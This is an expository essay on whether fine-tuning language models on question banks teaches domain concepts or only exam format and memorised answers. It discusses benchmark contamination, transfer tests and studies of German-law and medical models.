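# Whether training language models on question banks teaches domain concepts or only the test

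## Question banks, concepts and what a higher score can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The model learns many facts this way, but it has only practised continuing text, so it may follow a question with another question, as a web page might. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining, and it accounts for a growing share of recent gains in ability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

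Instruction tuning is a form of post-training in which a model is trained further on instructions or questions paired with the answers the developer wants. A question bank for this purpose contains thousands to millions of questions with answers, often written by another model. Each question is called an item. If a developer trains a model on a few hundred thousand medical items and its score on a medical exam goes up, the model may have a better grasp of medicine, but the higher score alone doesn't establish that, partly because of what the training rewards.

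Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes out the standard objective. Take a question I and an answer consisting of tokens C₁ to Cₙ. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σⱼ log P(Cⱼ | I, C₁, …, Cⱼ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the desired answer, given the question and the answer so far. It is computed only over the answer's tokens. If the answer to a question about kidney failure is the single letter B, training on that item only makes B more probable after that question. The model can lower the loss by applying the right rule or by recognising the question. Answers that spell out the reasoning give the model more to fit, but it can memorise those too.

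A model overfits when it fits the particulars of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Shi tried computing the training loss on the question as well as the answer. The models then fitted their training answers less closely and did better on unseen ones. The change helped most where long prompts came with short answers, as they generally do in a multiple-choice question bank.

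Researchers usually use benchmarks to avoid mistaking overfitting for skill. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the classic form, in which researchers split their data in two, train on one part and test on the other. This split is less reliable for language models because the test is a fixed set of items, usually public, while each developer chooses its own training data from the web, question banks and other models' output. Hardt also notes that researchers as a group can overfit to a benchmark by building models that exploit quirks in its data.

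### One item, worked through

A disease affects 1% of the people who come for screening. The test is positive in 90% of those who have the disease (its sensitivity) and in 9% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, use these numbers for mammograms, and they are easiest to follow as a head count. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive as well. So 9 of some 98 positives are real, or 9.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

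chance of disease = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891) ≈ 9.2%

If 10% of the population has the disease instead, the same test gives 90 true positives and 81 false positives per 1,000 people, so the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease rises to about 53%. A model that memorised "9%" would be far off.

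A domain concept here is a rule or idea of a subject that decides the answer to many different items. Bayes' rule is one, and even trained people get it wrong. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked physicians how likely cancer was after a positive mammogram, the estimates ran from 1% to 90%, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* reports that students and professionals often confuse the answer with the sensitivity or leave out the prevalence. Anyone writing a four-option version of the question would therefore include 90% as the tempting wrong choice.

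With the original numbers, the correct answer rounds to 9%, which is also the false-positive rate given in the question. A model that copied that figure would therefore be marked correct.

### Three ways to gain ten points

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model scores 60% on a medical benchmark, trains on a question bank, and then scores 70%.

A model that scores higher after training on a question bank may have learned concepts. For example, before training it might have given the test's sensitivity when asked for the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. If it now combines prevalence and error rates correctly, whatever the disease, it may have learned how to calculate that probability.

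The model may instead have become familiar with the format. Perhaps it could already do the calculation but lost the mark because it rambled when the scoring program required a letter, or because it favoured option A. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) mentions that this bias is particularly strong in smaller models. Training on a few thousand four-option items would fix these problems without teaching the model any medicine. This kind of gain is real, since a model that can't deliver what it knows is less useful than one that can, but it isn't the gain the developer was aiming for.

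The remaining possibility is that the screening item, or something close to it, was in the question bank, and the model now reproduces the answer.

All of these turn a wrong answer into the same right answer, and a benchmark score only counts right answers, so the ten points could come from one source or from a mixture that varies by item. A longer benchmark of the same kind would reduce the statistical error but not this ambiguity. The developer's own training measurements don't help either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that during contaminated fine-tuning, loss falls and accuracy rises just as they would if the model had really improved, so detection needs a measurement from outside the training run, such as withheld variants of the benchmark. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the more general point that high scores are "not self-interpreting".

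### Contamination and training on the test task

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training data. The equivalents include semantic duplicates, which are worded differently but teach the model all it needs to solve the test item. The training data are contaminated, for example, if the question bank includes the 1%, 90%, 9% item with its answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues coined the term "training on the test task" for practices that use knowledge of the evaluation in training, but not the test data themselves. An example is a developer who notices that the exam is full of four-option questions on screening and adds 5,000 new ones to the training data. The researchers regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude for the Mexico City Olympics.

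Practice on test-like questions can distort comparisons between models. "Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 pretrained models and found that, for the same amount of pretraining computation, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, and by 19 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Every model was then given the same extra practice, with roughly 100,000 multiple-choice items from other benchmarks for MMLU and some 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. These models are long obsolete, but the warning about comparing unequally prepared models still applies.

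It is less clear what the older models learned from the practice. A hundred thousand assorted multiple-choice questions plausibly teach a model mainly how to take multiple-choice tests, while six hundred thousand mathematics problems could well teach it some mathematics. "Training on the test task" describes how a developer chose the data, which may teach concepts, familiarity with the format, or both.

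The literature uses "contamination" and "leakage" loosely. *Task Contamination* (2023) applies its title phrase to training on examples of the task, and *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts a benchmark's prompts and its official training set as leakage. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) is stricter, and counts fine-tuning on the test part of a benchmark as contamination but not fine-tuning on the training part. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) likewise separates relatedness between tasks from leakage of individual test items. The strict usage seems better because the remedies differ. A developer can try to fix contamination by removing the training items that match test items (decontamination), but removing everything that resembles the task would remove the training itself.

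### A ladder of tests

Psychologists who study animals have long had this problem. When a crow solves a puzzle, they try to rule out every way it could have done so without the ability being tested. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) recommends their method for artificial agents, which is to use a battery of tests rather than a single test. For question banks, the battery contains tests that differ from the training items by varying amounts. Transfer is improvement on material that differs from the training items in a stated way, and each row of the table below gives a different way. The 1%, 90%, 9% item is assumed to have been in the question bank.

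| Test | In the example | What success rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | 1%, 90%, 9%, word for word | That the model cannot produce the answer at all | Pure recall |
| Paraphrase | "One visitor in a hundred has the disease…" | Recall that needs the exact wording | A link between these numbers and "9%" |
| New numbers | Prevalence of 10%, answer 53% | A stored answer | A recipe that works only for screening stories |
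| New item, same concept | Given that a mushroom is poisonous, is it red? | A recipe tied to diseases and tests | Dependence on the item format |
| New item format | No options; explain the result to a patient | Reliance on options and letters | How the model does beyond the concepts in the bank |
| Held-out concept | An item on drug dosage, when the bank had none | A gain confined to the concepts in the bank | Better exam technique |
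| Control benchmark | Another medical exam by other writers | A gain confined to one benchmark | A shared format, or exposure to both exams |
| Real case | A patient with a positive result | Skill that exists only on tests | Which part of the training produced it |

Each test needs many items, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Each test also needs the model's score from before training, because a model that could already apply Bayes' rule would pass most of these tests without the question bank.

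Changing the numbers in a question helps only if it changes the answer. If the sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, the result is 8.2%, and a memorised "9%" would probably still be the nearest option. If the prevalence changes, recall becomes a handicap. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) observed this in *The Riddle Riddle*, using 30 well-known riddles and 30 altered twins whose answers are literal. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse; in the twin, he leaves on Monday. Nine models, without extended reasoning, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the twins. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the better its odds of solving it (odds ratio 1.43) and the worse its odds on the twin (0.76). This is a correlation, and a riddle's fame may mislead models in other ways, but it is the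 pattern we would expect from models that reuse memorised answers such as the "9%". *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) had reported similar failures on simple school problems with one condition changed.

Answering a new question on the same concept takes more than recalling a practised answer. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students an hour's training on medical tests, then asked them what share of the poisonous mushrooms in a forest are red if 20% of all the mushrooms are red, and 20% of the red ones and 5% of the others are poisonous. (The answer is half.) Correct answers rose from 36% before the training to 64% after it. The training didn't mention mushrooms, though familiarity may explain a little of the rise, because the students had met the same question just before the training.

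*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models from leading developers on 100 items, in both English and Turkish. The models averaged 97.7%. One newly written item concerns a woman who has a 50% chance of carrying the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and has three unaffected sons. A carrier has three unaffected sons one time in eight, so Bayes' rule lowers her risk to 1 in 9. The models got this item wrong in five of ten attempts, choosing the same wrong option each time. It is a single item, but it shows that models can average very high scores on a subject while applying one of its concepts unreliably.

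Changing a question's format can also mislead by hiding what a model knows. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through a model's pretraining. Of the facts the model could already retrieve in some other format, it could retrieve 72.3% by the expected point in multiple choice, but only 31.9% in sentence completion. Failure on a free-response version of the screening item is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know Bayes' rule. People have the same trouble. Before any training, 68% of Feufel's students solved a problem stated in head counts, while 36% solved the mushroom problem, which used percentages, though the two problems also differed in story and numbers.

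The held-out concept test works differently from the tests above it in the table. It covers concepts that never appear in the question bank, whereas a held-out item is a test item absent from training, even though the bank may have covered its concept many times. There is no reason for practice on Bayes' rule to teach drug dosage, so failure on a held-out concept is not evidence against concept learning. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, similarly argues about its own design that when training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement shows only that there was nothing to transfer. A gain is more informative. If scores rise by 12 points on held-out items about concepts in the bank and by 9 points on concepts outside it, most of the improvement is probably exam technique or some general skill, leaving about 3 points for the concepts themselves.

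A control benchmark is a second test of the same subject or skill, used to detect gains that are limited to one exam. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow generalization" for improvement that reaches held-out items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. How well a flat control score supports that conclusion depends on the control. For a benchmark of mystery stories, the control was a set of detective puzzles on which the model scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. A flat score there may mean that the puzzles were too hard for the model. For logic puzzles, the control was a science quiz, and a flat score may mean that science has little to do with logic puzzles.

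Every item so far states the prevalence, but in a real case a doctor with a positive result has to decide which population the patient belongs to. In routine screening, the prevalence may be 1%, and a positive result then means a 9% chance of disease. If the patient came in with symptoms, the prevalence may be nearer 10%, and the same result means a 53% chance. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues therefore refuse to treat near-perfect accuracy on their items as readiness for genetic counselling. Real cases are also hard to mark. Of 98 patients correctly told "about 9%", nine have the disease, and the answer will look like a mistake to them.

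## Studies that vary the size and design of a domain question bank

If question banks teach domain concepts, a better bank should teach them better, and the difference should show on tests that don't resemble the bank. Researchers have tested this by training the same pretrained model on several banks and comparing its scores on the same test. It is much harder to change only one property of the bank at a time, because difficult questions tend to have longer answers and filtering a bank also shrinks it.

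### How a bank is made

The recipes differ mainly in what the generator, the model that writes the items, starts from.

They all build on Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2023. People write a small set of seed questions. The generator uses a few of them as examples to write new ones, which can serve as examples in later rounds, and a filter removes invalid and repetitive items. In *DS²-Instruct*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) tried a version with seed questions from specialist subjects. That version's mathematics questions clustered around a few verbs such as "calculate", "solve" and "find", perhaps because each round imitates the last.

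Templates spread the questions more evenly because they cover every concept, but they make the wording predictable. To build a tutor for courses on artificial intelligence, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *WisdomBot*, took 117 broad concepts from textbooks. They had ChatGPT split these into 981 narrower concepts and 1,196 questions a learner might ask, then inserted both into 39 templates. ChatGPT removed incoherent results, and experts wrote the answers with a model's help, which left 38,784 question-answer pairs.

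A generator can also take source passages, such as statutes or textbook chapters, and write questions that each passage answers. A reviewer can then check the answers against the passages.

Xu and colleagues' own method starts from a description of the task, without seeds or a chosen set of passages. The generator derives 50 keywords from this description. In each of 100 rounds, it adds concepts a learner would need beforehand and more advanced ones that build on them. A search through general documents supplies further keywords. The generator then writes questions on each keyword at the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use, from remembering to creating. For a keyword like "false positive", a remembering question might ask for the definition, and an applying question might give the numbers for a screening test.

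Filtering comes last. Some developers have another model review each item. Xu and colleagues use voting instead: the generator answers each question N times, and for each final answer a they compute

V(a) = (number of attempts that end in a) / N

The researchers drop a question if no answer reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the most common answer becomes the official one. They reason that a model is unlikely to repeat the same mistake. This is true of slips, but if a generator always confuses the sensitivity of a test with the chance of disease, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and that answer will become the official one. One of the researchers checked a sample of the finished items and found that about 9% of the school mathematics answers were invalid.

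### German statutes at four levels of difficulty

In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of turning German law into a question bank. Both start from sections of the statutes, including the civil, criminal and social codes and the constitution.

In the simple version, GPT-4 read a section and wrote questions and answers in one step. For example, it turned section 857 of the civil code, which provides that possession passes to the heir, into a question about which provision governs the inheritance of possession. The answer was "section 857".

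The graded version specifies questions at four levels. Level 1 questions cover what the clause provides. Level 2 questions are worded as a client would ask them, without naming the statute. For example, a man who is his late brother's sole heir asks whether he must wait for a court before he can access the belongings. Level 3 questions apply the rule to a story. In one, a tenant dies, an acquaintance removes valuables from the locked flat before the heir can travel there, and the acquaintance argues that the heir doesn't possess them yet. Level 4 questions require combining at least two sections.

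A model then reviewed the graded items and rejected those that were unanswerable, unsupported by the statute or redundant, which cut 31,777 candidates to 23,905. Most of the rejected items were in levels 1 and 2, as Bashir and colleagues write, but level 3 lost the largest share of its items, 37%, compared with 17% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. The model kept all 441 items at level 4, but they make up less than 2% of the bank, so questions that combine statutes probably contribute little to the graded bank's effect.

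The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) and tested them on four sets of questions. Two sets cover the civil code. The other two draw on LegalMC4, a collection of legal documents from the web, and include a passage with each question. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to the open questions. The researchers kept all items from each statute section together, in either the training set or the test set.

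| Model and bank | Civil code, multiple choice | Web documents, multiple choice | Civil code, open | Web documents, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 64.0% | 60.9% | 39.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama, simple bank | 64.2% | 59.9% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Llama, graded bank | 68.2% | 66.1% | 59.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, untrained | 67.0% | 66.8% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| Gemma, simple bank | 67.1% | 66.9% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
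| Gemma, graded bank | 75.1% | 71.2% | 76.4% | 54.5% |

The graded bank raised multiple-choice scores by about 4 to 8 points, while the simple bank changed them by no more than one point. The graded bank raised scores on open questions by 12 to 40 points. The simple bank also raised Gemma's scores on open questions, but it lowered Llama's by up to 7.6 points.

Because of the split by section, the models can't have made these gains by reciting answers from the bank. On the ladder, the test falls somewhere between new items on a practised concept and held-out concepts, because neighbouring sections often deal with the same idea, as several do with possession. The multiple-choice gains are the most convincing part of the study because they also carried over to a new item format, since the bank consisted of open questions.

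A good deal of the much larger gains on open questions probably comes from learning an answer style. Gemma ended up slightly ahead of GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) on the civil code, 76.4% to 74.7%, but 23 points behind it on the web documents. A small model seems unlikely to have understood the civil code better than GPT-5. More plausibly, it learned to give the kind of answer that the marking model scores highly, such as a short ruling with the section cited.

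Bashir and colleagues also ran general benchmarks, which can serve as a rough control. Gemma gained 2.9 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so part of its improvement in law may be general exam skill. Llama gained 4 to 5 points on the legal multiple-choice tests but only 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge, and it lost a point on MMLU, so its improvement looks specific to legal material.

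So the models learned something from the graded bank, but it isn't clear which of its features was responsible. Only the graded bank went through a reviewer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of grading from that of filtering. The graded bank was also half again as large as the simple one, which had 15,734 items, and the models went through each bank seven times, so the graded bank gave them correspondingly more training. The prompts differed too. The simple one, as printed, describes the generator as an expert in criminal, social and constitutional law but omits the civil code, even though two of the four tests cover it.

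Bashir and colleagues deliberately left the simple bank unfiltered, as a minimal baseline. They argue that a reviewer can only remove items, so the variety must come from the four levels. That is fair, but variety may not be what mattered. The experiment cannot rule out that a reviewer would have prevented Llama's 7.6-point loss. Training on all 31,777 unreviewed items, and on 15,734 reviewed ones, would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

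### More items

Xu and colleagues trained the Mistral-7B model on 1,000 to 6,000 of their items, and accuracy on all three benchmarks they plotted was still rising at 6,000. Among Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gains were smaller for larger models. They suggest that larger models rely less on such instruction data.

The scores before training suggest that the rise came partly from learning the answer format. GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Mistral scored 8.6% on it before training, presumably because its output often contained no readable choice, and 30.2% afterwards. About 16 points of that gain only brought the model up to chance. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could already handle the format, went from 26.32% to 26.35%. Across all seven benchmarks, Mistral gained 28 points on average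 and Qwen gained 6.

Qwen's gain of nearly 11 points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is harder to attribute to learning the format. But Xu and colleagues built each question bank from a description of the target benchmark's task, including its format, so the models were trained on the test task. The results are evidence of improvement only on held-out items from that benchmark.

Little of the improvement in a model's score on a subject test may come from learning the subject. In *Optimsyn*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the history questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The untrained model scored 22.8%. It scored 51.7% after training on a general-purpose bank of 2,500 items, which is too few assorted questions to teach that much history, and 49.6% after training on one with a million items. Training on the researchers' own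 bank, which a generator wrote from humanities books, raised the score to 57.0%, but they had steered the generator with sample questions from the same history test.

In the largest controlled study of the matter, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues trained 1,070 models on general, coding and mathematics data. For three base models, they compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 and found no consistent advantage for the larger number. They also measured each dataset's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Datasets with low perplexity for the base model tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted gains better than similarity of topic did. Topic still mattered, since mathematics data helped most with mathematics. But if models gain most from text they already predict well, much of the training must be drawing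 out existing abilities rather than adding new ones. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning.

Another problem with dose-response curves is that more items usually means more training. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of training steps at 51,200. They trained Olmo3-7B on either 51,200 worked solutions once or 3,200 of them sixteen times. Repetition produced higher scores, by 34.0% to 11.5% on GPQA and by 39.2% to 22.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

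Much of the explanation seems to be that models trained on a single pass finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, against 89% for models trained on 32 passes over a smaller set. An unfinished answer gets no marks, regardless of what the model has learned. Kopiczko and colleagues regard the full explanation as an open problem, but researchers comparing a small bank with a large one should check how many answers the models completed.

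Results diverge at larger scales. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth of Instruction Set*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on random subsets of a pool of about 650,000 mathematics items. Scores on MATH were close to flat, at 56.4% with 20,000 items, 59.1% with 50,000 and 58.6% with 100,000. When they used a general pool of 2 million items, models trained on the whole pool sometimes did worse on a test of difficult requests than models trained on part of it. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) reports steady improvement from the low hundreds of thousands up to a million items, but it used a benchmark on which a model judges chat responses, so we can learn little from it about any particular subject.

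The best case for very large banks comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). Four successive banks of roughly 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million worked solutions produced models that scored 12.7%, 25.3%, 38.7% and 53.3% on AIME 2025. The recipe also changed at every step, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. The last step raised the score by nearly 15 points with only a fifth more items.

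This study is valuable because the team set four benchmarks aside while choosing the final recipe. The final model improved on its starting point from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, from 2.0% to 42.7% on HMMT, another mathematics competition, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on a later batch of programming problems. HMMT is a proper control benchmark because it has different writers and played no part in the choice of recipe, and the gain there is probably too large to be explained by format alone. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard questions from many academic fields, the score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. The exam may simply have been too hard for a model of this size. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if a million worked solutions teach a model to solve mathematics and programming problems but little about other subjects.

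Large banks can also contain more contamination from test questions. *MegaScience* (2025) removed reworded test questions from four science banks, and average scores fell for three of them, by between 0.2 and 1.6 points. These drops are small next to the gains above but comparable to many of the differences between competing banks.

About a thousand questions are often enough to teach a model how to take a test. Adding tens of thousands more can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what they contain.

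### Variety and difficulty

Wu and colleagues tried to measure what is in them. Their "coverage" is roughly variety: they place every item on a two-dimensional map by meaning, lay a grid over the map and count the occupied cells. Their "depth" is how much an item has to teach. They estimate it from how far some initial training reduces the model's loss per token on the item's answer, multiplied by the number of skills the question needs, and then rank each item against its neighbours on the map. They assembled 36 banks of 20,000 items each and fitted

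log(loss) = β₀ + β₁ log(depth) + β₂ log(coverage)

where the loss is the trained model's loss on other items from the same pool. Both coefficients were negative, so deeper and more varied banks did better, and the two measures explained over 70% of the variation. For coverage this is a little circular. The more of a pool a bank covers, the more it resembles a random sample of that pool, and the test was a random sample of that pool.

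Their selection experiment is more persuasive. They took the deepest item from each region of the map. Training on 20,000 mathematics items chosen this way gave 62.2% on MATH, compared with 58.6% for 100,000 random items. Some of the advantage may come from the form of the answers, since the pool mixed one ordinary mathematics set with three sets of long worked solutions, and the selection could have changed their proportions.

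With very small banks, however, adding items helps more than choosing them for their similarity to the test. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on about 1,000 items similar to the test's hard questions gave a score of 33.6% on those questions, against 28.4% for 1,000 random items. Doubling the number of items to 2,000 raised the score by more, about 7 points.

Guha and colleagues found that, with the number of items held at 31,600, taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing the best eight or sixteen. This probably doesn't contradict the case for variety, because adding lower-ranked sources also adds weaker questions, whereas Wu and colleagues varied coverage at a fixed depth. Xu and colleagues also kept the number of items fixed, at 6,000 for each of four pipelines. Their own varied bank beat the other three by 2 to 4 points with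 Qwen, the model whose scores are least distorted by format. This benefit is modest and appears on the benchmarks for which they designed the banks.

The evidence on difficulty is more limited. Guha and colleagues got better results when they selected questions by a model's rating of their difficulty, or by the length of a model's response, than with the filters developers normally use on pretraining data. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images and text, found that filtering its 583,000 items by difficulty or length lowered performance, and attributed this to less variety in the answers. Neither result isolates the effect of difficulty, because harder questions need longer solutions, which also give the model more reasoning to imitate. The German law study doesn't isolate it either, since Bashir and colleagues never trained a model on one level alone. The client-style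 questions of level 2 may have produced most of the improvement, and the harder ones very little.

### Wrong answers

Developers spend a lot of effort on removing errors from question banks, and it is surprisingly hard to show that this pays off.

Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026), in *IKS-Instruct*, built a question bank for teaching Indian Knowledge Systems, which here covers classical texts, traditional methods of recitation and the arithmetic shortcuts known as Vedic mathematics. Before filtering, 67% of the automatically written arithmetic demonstrations contained errors. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on successive versions of the bank, and five other models marked the results out of 10. A version with 13,882 pairs scored 6.39, a later one with about 20,000 scored 6.33, and a heavily curated one with 7,130 scored 6.12.

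These results don't show that curation does harm. The best version was about 61% Tamil, unlike the later bank, so the versions differ in language as well as size and quality. They overlap, but the small one isn't a subset of the large one. Curation removed 71% of the arithmetic pairs, presumably including good practice material. The test is also low on the ladder, because the researchers drew its 1,201 items from the dataset itself. The differences are small enough that Singaravelu and colleagues say the versions did not separate cleanly. A general-purpose model without this training scored 6.54, higher than all three.

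Kopiczko and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. They sorted a model's worked solutions to mathematics problems by whether the final answer was right, then trained Olmo3-7B on only the right ones or only the wrong ones. After sixteen passes through the data, the model trained on wrong solutions did better on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%), and about equally well on AIME 2025. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have been more useful to train on. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and found none that helped significantly.

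This probably doesn't carry over to banks with short answers. A worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, and the model trains on all of them, most of which may be sound even when the last line is wrong. An answer in the German law bank is only a sentence or two, so if it wrongly says that the heir must wait for a court, the error is most of what the model trains on. Xu and colleagues, whose questions mostly have a definite short answer, found that accuracy fell on all the benchmarks they checked when they skipped the voting filter, though the filter removes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers.

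Even with long solutions, the quality of the model that writes them matters once the bank grows. Kopiczko and colleagues used solutions written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, and measured the share of test problems the trained model solved in at least one of several attempts. When they quadrupled the amount of training and allowed larger banks, the best result fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with the smaller model's solutions and rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with the larger model's.

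## Specialised medical models on unseen tests

Medicine is the best field for studying the results of this kind of training. It has the largest public exam banks, and developers have released many medical models adapted from general-purpose ones, so anyone can test a medical model against the model it came from. That comparison is simple in principle, but developers often skipped it or did it incorrectly.

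### Comparing a model with its own base

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, complained that developers often compared medical models with unrelated ones, or under different conditions. They compared each of seven medical language models only with its base model, the general-purpose model it was built from. The two models in each pair have the same size and architecture, so if the test is equally fair to both, any difference in score should come from the medical training.

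Treating them equally is hard because models are sensitive to a prompt's wording and layout. For each model and test, Jeong and colleagues tried 11 layouts with each of 10 sets of solved examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on separate validation questions.

The choice of prompt made a big difference. For example, the medical model Clinical-Camel did best when asterisks surrounded the word "Question", while its base model, Llama 2, did best with hash signs in front of it. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, compared the two on 11 tests. When both models were given the prompts that suited Clinical-Camel, it beat Llama 2 on 6 tests and lost on none. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on 4.

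The score for a pair is the average difference over the n items of a test:

difference = (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − bᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the medical model answers item i correctly and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the same for the base model. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute zero to the difference. To see how much the difference depends on the particular items, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples of n items from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference for each sample. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of the results lay entirely on one side of zero, and a tie otherwise.

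Suppose that on a 100-item test, the medical model gets 12 items right that the base model gets wrong, and the base model gets 7 right that the medical model gets wrong (invented figures). The medical model leads by 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to 13.5, which includes zero, so the result counts as a tie. A tie on a small test therefore doesn't mean the models are equally good.

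### Few wins on exams

Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with their base models, using three solved examples in each prompt (the "three-shot" setting). The medical models did better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. The tests were mostly exam questions. Some tests have only 100 to 300 items, so the ties could hide gains of a few points, but small test sizes can't explain why losses were about three times as common as wins.

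Less careful methods would have suggested that medical models usually win. In the extended study, they won 9.0% of the exam comparisons with no solved examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"). That figure rose to 74.2% when the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any higher score as a win.

Many of the losses probably had little to do with medicine. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to answering with an option's letter, three-shot losses fell from 38% to 15%, while wins stayed at about 11%. Medical training often seems to have made models worse at giving a readable answer, but not much better or worse at choosing one.

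The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same training questions before testing, so that both had the same practice with the format. The medical models then won 53.8% of the exam comparisons and lost none. One of them, BioMedGPT, had lost 12 of its 13 three-shot comparisons but won 3 of 4 after fine-tuning. So the medical training had taught the models something that didn't show in their usual answers, though the average gain was only 1.6 points.

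These results are only indirect evidence about question banks, because developers adapted most of these models through continued pretraining, or further training on plain text, mainly PubMed research articles and clinical guidelines. Jeong and colleagues point out that the base models' original training data may already have included much of the same text. Training on questions might still help a model that gains little from more training on articles.

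### Multiple-choice and free-answer banks

Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) tested question banks more directly in *M-QALM*. They collected 22 medical datasets, 16 multiple-choice and 6 requiring written answers, and fine-tuned four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on one type or the other. The multiple-choice bank had about 197,000 training items, nearly all from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The written-answer bank had about 47,000.

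The researchers kept ten multiple-choice datasets and four free-answer ones out of training. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on six of the ten.

| Test left out of training | Items | Before | After multiple-choice training | After free-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 38.1% | 59.6% | 40.8% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 44.1% | 59.6% | 46.7% |
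| Anatomy | 135 | 40.7% | 54.1% | 38.5% |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 49.0% | 62.0% | 49.0% |
| Ophthalmology | 92 | 27.2% | 31.5% | 19.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 40 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 15.0% |

Multiple-choice training helped on the larger tests. The first four rows are subjects from MMLU. Across the six MMLU subjects in the study, Llama 2's average rose from 41.1% to 58.1%. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the models can acquire medical knowledge this way.

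They also tested the chat version of Llama 2, which had general instruction tuning instead of training on the medical bank, and it averaged 50.7% on the same six subjects. General instruction tuning thus produced more than half of the 17-point gain, leaving about 7 points that the medical bank may have added. Flan-T5, a smaller model that was already instruction-tuned, gained only about half a point on average from the same bank. I would therefore put the medical part of Llama 2's gain well below 17 points, though Flan-T5 is an imperfect guide because it differs in size and architecture.

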